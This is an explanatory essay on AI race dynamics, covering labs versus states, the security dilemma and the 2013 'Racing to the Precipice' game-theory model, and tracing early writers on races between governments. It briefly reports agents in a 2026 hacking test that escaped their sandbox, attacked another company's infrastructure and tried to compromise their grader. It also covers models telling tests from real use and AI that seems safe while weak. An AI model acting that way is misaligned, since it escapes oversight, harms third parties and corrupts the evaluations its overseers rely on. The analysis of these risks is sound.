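# From rival labs to rival nations: how the analysis of the AI race changed

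## What is an AI race, and why does it matter who the racers are?

An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up its AI work, or cuts its work on safety, because it fears that another side will build very powerful AI first. The sides may be labs, which are the organisations (usually companies) that train the most capable AI models, or states, above all the United States and China. Most writers use "very powerful AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would handle most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A few researchers maintain that AGI already exists, but superintelligence is still hypothetical.

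Not every competition over AI is a race in this sense. Two firms can compete to sell a better chatbot without either testing its product less carefully because of the other. Countries can compete this way too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts the view that AI is a winner-take-all game, in which the loser faces complete strategic subordination, with the view that it is a standard technological race, in which countries try to stay competitive for familiar economic and strategic reasons. A government that believes the winner takes all has far more reason to take risks with safety.

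### Basic terms

The prize in a winner-take-all race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI might produce one. AI systems already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems. If they came to do most of the research as well, each generation could help build the next one faster, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. The leading state might then become able to locate a rival's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, and so neutralise its nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart these efforts even if a superintelligence devised them, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But even if they are right, a race can start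 if the people in charge believe that winning would bring a decisive advantage.

Espionage comes up so often in this debate because an AI model can be stolen by copying a file. Training produces an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file containing the weights, and enough computing power, can run the model without paying to train it.

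The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for governments, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. It can arise in ordinary training because developers cannot write down everything they want. Instead, they reward a system for behaviour that scores well on a measurable stand-in, and capable systems often find ways to score well that nobody wanted. Good scores also don't show that a system has the goals its developers intended, as Rendall and colleagues point out, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

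In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

Whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The July incident may meet the European definition, but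 it does not meet the stricter one, since OpenAI could still pause its training afterwards. Even under the stricter definition, loss of control need not involve rebellion. It can be active, when AI systems undermine human oversight, or passive, when people stop exercising that oversight.

Racing makes all this worse because safety work takes time and money. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a side that fears defeat will be tempted to skip some of the safety work. A serious accident could then harm everyone, including people in countries that never joined the race. And when several parties disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

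### Companies and states as units of analysis

An argument about an AI race needs a unit of analysis, meaning the decision-maker, which here can be the company or the state. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among around five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen) and the other between two superpowers.

A company six months behind a rival can raise money, hire the rival's engineers, or release its next model after fewer tests. If it fails, its owners lose their investment. A state in the same position has other options, including cutting off the rival's supply of chips, stealing its model weights and threatening an attack. It fears coming under the rival's control. Companies and states also differ in whom they can turn to if a rival breaks a promise to slow down. The choice to treat the racers as companies or states therefore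 determines what they want, what they can do to each other and who can enforce a deal, often before the analysis begins.

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Profit, market share, survival as a business; sometimes a declared mission | Security, power, prosperity, survival of its political order |
| Budget | Revenue, investors, loans; Ferguson assumes $4–9 trillion of investment by four US firms over five years | Taxes and public debt, on which defence, interest and welfare also make claims |
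| Law | Obeys it, and lobbies to change it | Makes it; can restrict exports or take over a company |
| Espionage | A crime | A standing function of its agencies |
| Force | None that is lawful | Police, armed forces, cyberattack |
| Treaties | Cannot sign them; signs contracts, within the limits of antitrust law | Can sign them, but no higher authority enforces them |
| Accountability | Shareholders, customers, courts, regulators | Voters or a ruling party; courts and legislatures where these are independent |
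| Ways to leave the race | Sell up, merge, change product, go bankrupt | Negotiate limits, rely on an ally, accept second place |

The budget row is a poor guide to what Washington could spend if it decided to race in its own right. Ferguson compares the companies' trillions with the $10 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing and standards office, and remarks that a senior researcher at a top lab earns more. The comparison shows how little Washington spends on overseeing AI. Public money has limits too. Since 2024 the United States has paid more in interest on its debt than it spends on defence.

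Deals between companies would seem easier to enforce than deals between nations, because companies live under a government that can write rules and punish cheats. But current antitrust law may hinder such deals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models' capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, could treat such a pact as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Congress could create a new exemption or impose a common pace on every company in the country. But in its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and a June 2026 executive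 order only asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review before release.

States have no such authority above them to ask. As the political scientist Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a policy that rewards everyone when all cooperate may therefore bring disaster to a state that cooperates alone. He added that leaders cannot commit their successors. Companies with binding contracts largely avoid this problem. Deals between states can also be poorly documented. In November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement.

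The table makes each actor look more single-minded than it is. Amodei's company wants to sell its models and also to get labs to compete on safety. The American government has declared a goal of global AI dominance, yet has repeatedly loosened its controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. People who argue from what "the United States" wants are simplifying, and sometimes their conclusion depends on the simplification.

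### The security dilemma

When the racers are states, the "security dilemma" from the study of international politics applies. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), for situations in which one state's steps to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. The resulting spiral of hostility leaves nobody better off.

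Jervis explained the security dilemma by contrast with everyday life. A householder can put bars on the windows and become safer without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a strong fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat and tended to overlook that German colonies and trade had long been vulnerable to British ships.

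For Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends mainly on how much harm a state would suffer if it trusted another and was wrong. A state that could bear the harm can wait to see what its rival does, but one that would be ruined must act on the first ambiguous sign. He cited the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Similarly, someone who expects superintelligence to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage will find waiting intolerable, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, can be patient. The harm also depends on who the rival is. Jervis observed that states fear losing their sovereignty less when the other side shares their values, so extreme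 ideological differences make the dilemma worse.

The dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, and is worst when others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Much of AI is ambiguous in this way. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic developed in 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, which it presented as a precaution, but an attacker could use the same ability to break into systems. Ferguson reports the argument that attackers have the advantage for now because they need only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all, though he acknowledges that the advantage may shift back.

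### Companies racing inside states that race

A private company with commercial rivals built Mythos, but Ferguson thinks it mattered much more for the race between the superpowers than for the race between American firms, because for at least six months the United States would have such a model and China would not. He suggests that Beijing might act first, perhaps by asserting control over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. This suggestion is conjecture, and his evidence for the mood in Beijing is mainly an article in which the head of China's State Security calls for research on risks from frontier technologies and for the protection of strategic assets. Even without the war scenario, though, one country could plausibly see a product launch in another as a shift in the balance of power.

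Rivalry between countries also affects the race between companies. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on the voluntary review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. The delay left American companies freer to race one another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers and industry leaders invoke an arms race to resist domestic regulation, especially in the United States but also in China. One American political fund argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. It has raised more than $125 million in a year, with backing from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

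The same person can worry about both races, as Amodei does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worries about a commercial "race to the bottom", but also that a lab which declines to build the technology leaves it to authoritarian powers. In May his company had urged Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

It is less certain that China is racing in the sense defined above. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. They also fear that the story could come true if Beijing began to believe it. Ferguson, by contrast, takes the superpower race as given. The two governments have started to talk. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should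 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November 2026 that they would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, while still competing for supremacy.

### A gradual and incomplete change

The focus of writing on AI strategy changed gradually. The earliest writers discussed governments, later ones discussed unnamed "teams" and labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and from about 2017 a growing number discussed the United States and China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says the geopolitical view has dominated public debate only since 2022. Companies remain part of the analysis. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 begins with outside evaluators inside individual labs, moves on to common industry standards in democratic countries, and ends with global agreements, so it needs companies and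 states to work together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same point about any slowdown, because companies are reluctant to slow down for fear of their competitors and Trump has rejected the idea for fear of China.

Much of the theory, however, dates from a time when the racers were teams without territory, armies or spies. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race, from 2013, describes such teams. It is an open question whether its results apply to two nuclear powers, and whether a few governments would find it easier to stop than many companies would. Races between nations also raise questions that hardly arose when the racers were firms. A government might seize the leading project on its own soil, and its rival might steal the weights or attack the data centre before the work is finished. People may care much more about whether a democracy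 or a dictatorship wins than about which company does, and may therefore accept more risk. Presidents and generals, who are trained to deal with threats from other states, may also fail to see the danger of an AI system escaping its makers' control, which lab leaders at least had reason to study.

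## What did the model of rival AI teams conclude?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which AI developers can finish sooner by cutting their safety work. It assumes that the first true AI would be extremely powerful, and it uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to work out how careful the competitors would be. In the model, teams can rationally choose to make a disaster likely even though they would all suffer from it.

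### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, a single number that stands for its talent, money and other resources. This number is random, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

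After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The maximum capability µ also determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. Dropping all precautions always adds one point to a team's score, while the gap in capability between two teams can be anything up to µ points. If µ is 10, capability will usually decide the race, but if µ is 0.1, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping precautions that the other keeps.

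Even in such a race, a team has a reason to take some precautions, because the winner has to live with the AI it builds. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book in which Bostrom restated the model, points out that a team that neglects safety entirely is trying to take over a world that will be worth nothing. A team would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable.

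### Teams that know nothing about capability

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

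Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. The number of teams makes no difference here. More rivals mean more teams to overtake, but also a smaller chance that overtaking any one of them is enough to win.
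2. Winning gives the team an expected value of s, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it s(1 − e). Winning is therefore better by se, and the extra chance of winning is worth se × ε/µ.
3. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n. Rearranging gives s = µ/(en).

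Each team could gain by cutting its precautions if all the teams were more careful than this, or by adding some if they were all less careful. When µ is larger than en, the formula gives a safety level above the maximum of 1, so every team takes full precautions. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and zero otherwise.

The derivation also explains why a crowded race is dangerous. When there are more teams, a team gains just as much from a small cut in safety, but the cut adds less risk because that team's carelessness is less likely to matter.

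### Teams that know more

With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team can then be careful, since it will probably win anyway, while a weak team is unlikely to win unless it takes risks. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team still always wins, so the dangerous races are those in which even the best team is weak.

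With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and what matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ (delta). If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by lowering its own to about s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader is any more careful than that, the second team does better by overtaking. The leader can therefore be more careful as its margin grows, from taking hardly any precautions when its rival is close to taking full precautions when its margin is wide.

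The table shows all three cases. Its percentages are calculated from the formulas with µ = 1 and e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues plotted the formulas only as curves.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ up to en | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ up to en − e + 1 | 67% | 83% |
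| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ up to e | 67% | 83% |

With two teams and no information, each team chooses s = 1/(1 × 2), or one half, so the risk is 50%. With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team has an average capability of two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the risk is 67%. With public information, the average gap between the two teams is one third, which gives the same risk.

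Private and public information are equally dangerous here only because µ is no larger than 1. When µ is larger, the formula for public information gains an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). Once µ is large enough, the risk with private information becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ). If µ is 2 and the other numbers stay the same, the risk for two teams is 0% without information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

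### The four conclusions and their exceptions

The most straightforward result is that a race is safer when µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is higher. This holds in all three cases, and when µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to raise µ, because it depends largely on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gives little advantage.

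There is more that people can do about enmity. Lowering it always reduces the risk, and in the two-team example without information, halving it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) used this result to study a promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. In its version of the model, such a promise works like lower enmity, because it leaves the loser less badly off. If firms pledged half of the prize to causes that they valued as highly as winning it themselves, the effective enmity would halve.

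More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers. But they noted that with private information and a high µ, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for instance, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the general rule by a different route, showing that splitting an industry into more competitors shifts its fixed resources towards speed.

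According to the abstract of the 2013 paper, the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, the greater the danger. This conclusion attracted the most interest because one might expect teams that understand their situation to behave more sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues called this effect an information hazard, a harm that comes from people knowing something true.

The abstract is too sweeping. In the model, complete ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that can see it is well behind has little reason to take risks if it would not much mind the leader succeeding.

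Secrecy is safer when µ is high. With private information, a dangerous race requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, so the risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, it requires only that the second team be close to the leader, so the risk falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised teams to share what they know when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They conceded that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

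Bostrom returned to the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition, while openness about safety measures was plausibly good. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points the other way on capabilities. In it, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The 2013 model could not have produced this result, because its teams choose their precautions once and never react to what a rival does next. The conclusion about information is therefore the least secure of the four.

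### What the model leaves out

Teams in the model decide only how careful to be. They cannot steal a rival's work or use force to stop it, and there is no government that could inspect them, punish them or take one of them over. Armstrong and colleagues recommended joint projects and agreements to take more precautions than teams would at equilibrium, but the game contains no treaties or contracts. It can therefore show how much danger an agreement might remove, but not whether anyone would keep it.

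Every team also feels the same enmity towards every other, and that enmity never exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that it could be higher among teams that "hate each other so much that an AI-disaster is preferable" to a rival's triumph, but they set this possibility aside. Unequal attitudes may matter less than one would think. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) analyses a related game whose players differ in how they weigh victory against catastrophe. They still all adopt the same level of restrictions on the technology in any equilibrium where they do not choose at random. Unlike in the 2013 model, though, the players first develop a risky technology and then use it in a contest with one another.

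The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In a comment printed in *Superintelligence 28*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI designed to work closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. His objection is strongest for ordinary products, whose failures customers can see, and weaker for a danger that appears only after a system becomes very powerful, because customers cannot reward a company for avoiding a failure that nobody has yet seen.

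Real races also take time, and competitors can see themselves falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' safety choices were affected by their position in the race and their opponent's behaviour. Falling behind was linked to unsafe choices, which resembles the model's prediction that weak teams gamble. But this finding came from exploratory analysis rather than a test planned in advance, and the risk in the experiment fell on the individual player rather than on everyone.

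The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that every team knows exactly how likely its own precautions are to prevent a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues did not present any of these assumptions as realistic. In a footnote they listed possible refinements, including uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time. The abstract of the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice* adds that if the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis", they point to ways of making AI development safer.

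The formulas do not depend on whether a team is a company or a country. The word "team" suggests a group of engineers, but Armstrong and colleagues proposed "building trust between nations and groups" as a way to reduce enmity. In later work using the model, Bova and colleagues treat the competitors as firms, while *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats them as two states with the same payoffs.

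## Whom did the earliest writers expect to race?

Shulman and Armstrong, two of the three researchers who built the 2013 model of rival teams, had earlier written about a race between states. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared the control of advanced AI with the control of nuclear weapons. In 2011 the two continued the comparison in *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*, a long abstract for a planned paper, in which all the racers are governments. It is therefore inaccurate to describe the analysis as starting with labs and later moving on to nations.

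Both men signed the 2011 text, but the authorship of the 2009 paper is less clear. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, credit it to Shulman alone, while the publication list of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives Armstrong as his co-author. Shulman and Sotala both worked for MIRI at some point, so it's hard to say which record is more reliable.

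### An arms race between states

An intelligence explosion is the accelerating progress that might follow once AI systems did most AI research themselves. In 2009 some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down so that people would have time to make it safe. Others replied that regulation would not work because countries compete, and pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

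Shulman and Armstrong worried that faster research, rather than AI weapons as such, could upset the balance of power. A state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a government might start an "AI Manhattan Project", modelled on the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and have advanced AI to itself for a few months or years. If it used that time to set off an intelligence explosion, its rivals might fall many generations behind in technology within months. In a hypothetical case, a country whose research ran at forty times the normal speed would make twenty years of progress during a six-month lead. One new generation of weapons would probably not let a state disarm a nuclear rival safely, but a lead of many generations might.

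Shulman and Armstrong cited the dates at which the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb as evidence that a state could get such a lead: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the United States even though its spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain took seven although it had been a partner in the project. These gaps may be a poor guide to AI, because someone who steals a model's weights has no equivalent of uranium or plutonium to produce. They recognised that much would depend on whether the leader's technology advanced faster than it spread.

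They also thought AI might be far more dangerous to develop than the bomb. Some Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a nuclear test could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis in 1946 supported that conclusion, although by then the tests had already taken place. History offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe, because the leaders of the 1940s had little reason to believe they faced that choice.

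Shulman and Armstrong warned that an AI system could appear benevolent in safety tests while it was weak, then cause great harm once it was powerful. They believed that careful, centralised work with plenty of time would very probably avoid this, but a race might not allow that time. A state could speed up its research by giving its AI systems more computing power to run faster or in more copies, but human supervisors would then be unable to follow what the systems were doing. The powers that were most optimistic about the risks, or cared least about them, would be more likely to take the lead. The 2013 model later had the same central mechanism, with teams in place of governments.

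### More to gain from control, but harder to agree

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. The gain is larger because states can live with a new nuclear power, whereas an AI project that could start an intelligence explosion would endanger every state, including the one that ran it. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. With AI, an accident could harm everyone, and success could put the other states at the winner's mercy.

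They gave several reasons why agreement would be harder:

- AI has enormous peaceful uses, and few politicians would give these up to reduce a distant and unfamiliar danger. An outright ban would need strong evidence that the danger was both near and very high.
- Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. AI research requires only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country's territory.
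- States can punish a country after they catch it breaking a nuclear agreement. A country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish.

The argument about inspection has weakened most, because the most capable models now come from huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a few researchers with ordinary computers. The argument about punishment does not depend on how AI is built, and it remains a serious obstacle for anyone who expects a decisive strategic advantage.

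Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help if they gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers could then enforce safety rules on everyone else and proceed slowly. But this solution requires somebody to win the race first. Shulman and Armstrong acknowledged that a national monopoly on AI could also lead to permanent totalitarianism.

Their analysis does not include private companies. In a comment below the text, a reader asked whether a corporate arms race was also worth considering, and mentioned IBM.

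### Unnamed teams

Other early writers also had governments in mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, whose 1997 essay *Nanotechnology and International Security* urged nations to surrender some of their sovereignty so that others could verify arms control agreements. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers gave China as an example.

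In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) quoted this passage and called a race between the United States and China a reasonable possibility. He expected governments to end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with the leading company, but he was much less sure which company that would be. The LessWrong version mentions Google and Goldman Sachs, while a version he last updated in 2016 mentions Google and Facebook.

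Tomasik thought that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate. Governments that understood the danger could also order private developers to stop. But he worried that warning governments about a race might make them start one sooner. On balance he favoured discussing the risk of a race openly, since the basic idea was already familiar from films and governments would be less likely to panic if they had decades to negotiate.

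The 2013 model, published in the same year as Tomasik's essay, probably descends from the earlier work on states. Shulman and Armstrong had promised a model in which the risk of disaster depended on the number of competitors, the randomness of development times, how much speed a competitor could gain by taking risks, and how strongly competitors wanted to be the first to develop safe AI. The 2013 model has close equivalents of these in the number of teams, their random capability, µ and enmity, but its competitors are "development teams" rather than states.

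Other writers used similarly neutral words. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that AGI might give overwhelming power to "the groups that control" it, and the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed these ideas, defines an AI arms race as a contest between "multiple parties". Such words suited a general theory because nobody knew who would build AGI. They also allowed a theory rooted in work on states to be applied later to companies.

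### How far ahead would the leader be?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether one "project" could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The word can mean a company's research division, a government programme or a few people working on their own. His answer depended on how long the leader would need to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and how far behind the next project would be.

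If that transition took only days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had begun. If it took decades, other projects would have time to catch up or copy the leader's work, and several would probably advance together. If it took months or a few years, the outcome would depend on the size of the lead. A project six months ahead would finish a three-month transition before any other project started, but other projects would be going through the transition at the same time for most of a three-year one.

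To judge how large leads tend to be, Bostrom looked at earlier races for strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb, satellites and human spaceflight. The gaps varied greatly. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, but the first American flew in space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin. All these races were between states. Bostrom had no comparable record for companies building a technology that could dominate the world, so he based even his estimate of a lab's possible lead on what governments had done.

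Bostrom treated the size of the winning project as a separate question. Some routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain in software, would need many kinds of experts and expensive equipment, which favours large, well-funded organisations. But if AI lacked only one crucial idea, a small team or even a single programmer might supply it. A government would find it hard to notice such a team in time. It could more easily notice a large project, which Bostrom thought it might then take over.

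A lead also matters only if its holder is willing to use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to dominate the world. Bostrom thought that human organisations might hold back for reasons such as fear of failure and internal disagreement, but that a superintelligence acting on its own goals might not have these inhibitions. This is a danger whether a company or a state builds the superintelligence.

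Bostrom added that rivalry could harm safety because competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik objected that they would also withhold what they learned about making it more capable. Secrecy would then slow both the race and the safety work, and he could not tell which effect would be larger.

### Google, DeepMind and OpenAI

Companies became more prominent mainly because some started trying to build AGI, so anyone who feared that the wrong people might build it first now had a specific company to worry about. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, made general AI its declared aim. Google bought it in January 2014, which gave a small research group the money and computers of one of the world's richest firms.

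Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who worried. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Musk an email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, the same phrase Shulman and Armstrong used, but his would be a private project competing with another company.

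OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its founders said publicly that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without the need to make a profit. The emails show that they also wanted a counterweight to Google. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared this fear, and told Musk that the control he was seeking over OpenAI could make him a dictator too.

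In the terms of the 2013 model, the founders felt considerable enmity towards the leading team and responded by adding another team to the race. In the model, greater enmity and more teams both usually make a disaster more likely. The founders could have answered that the model assumes equal enmity among all teams and leaves out which team would be a good winner. If they were right that one company's monopoly would be dangerous, a second lab might reduce that danger while increasing the risk of an accident.

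### The lab period

For a short period, from the purchase of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI until about 2018, the founders and staff of these labs, their funders, and the safety researchers around them saw the AI race as one between labs. This view was less typical of people theorising about AI than of those building it. The Asilomar Principles of 2017 asked "teams" developing AI to cooperate and avoid cutting corners on safety. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

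Some people in this circle doubted that companies would stay in charge. Altman wrote on his blog in 2015 that once governments became serious about superhuman AI, they were "likely to out-resource any private company". Tomasik, who thought governments would dominate, quoted him in support.

The lab writers assumed that there would be few leading projects, that the people running them would know each other, and that personal trust and public promises could therefore influence the race. They also tended to assume that governments would leave the labs alone. OpenAI could plausibly keep its charter's promise to help a safety-conscious project if that project were in London, but the American government might forbid it to help one in Beijing.

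## Why did attention move to governments after 2017?

The assumption that governments would leave the labs alone became harder to defend in the summer of 2017. In July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. On 1 September, in a lesson for the start of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). He also said that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its technology if it came first.

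Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, responded three days later. He thought competition between nations for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, as Gajanan reported in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III* (2017). The Moscow Times quotes a second message, in which he suggested that an AI might start the war if it decided that striking first was the most likely way to win. In the same month, his OpenAI co-founders reminded him of his fear that the head of DeepMind would become a dictator. Musk was worried about both the race between labs and the race between nations, and the race between nations could lead to war before anyone had built the AI they were racing for.

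### Governments were already interested

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI out of the labs to the forefront of international politics. His speech was easy to quote, but Russia was investing far less than the United States or China, and other governments had acted earlier. The defence analyst Paul Scharre lists some of these earlier steps in his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of the Chinese military's plans for AI. The Pentagon was already counting on AI to renew its technological dominance, and the Obama administration had published a national research plan in October 2016.

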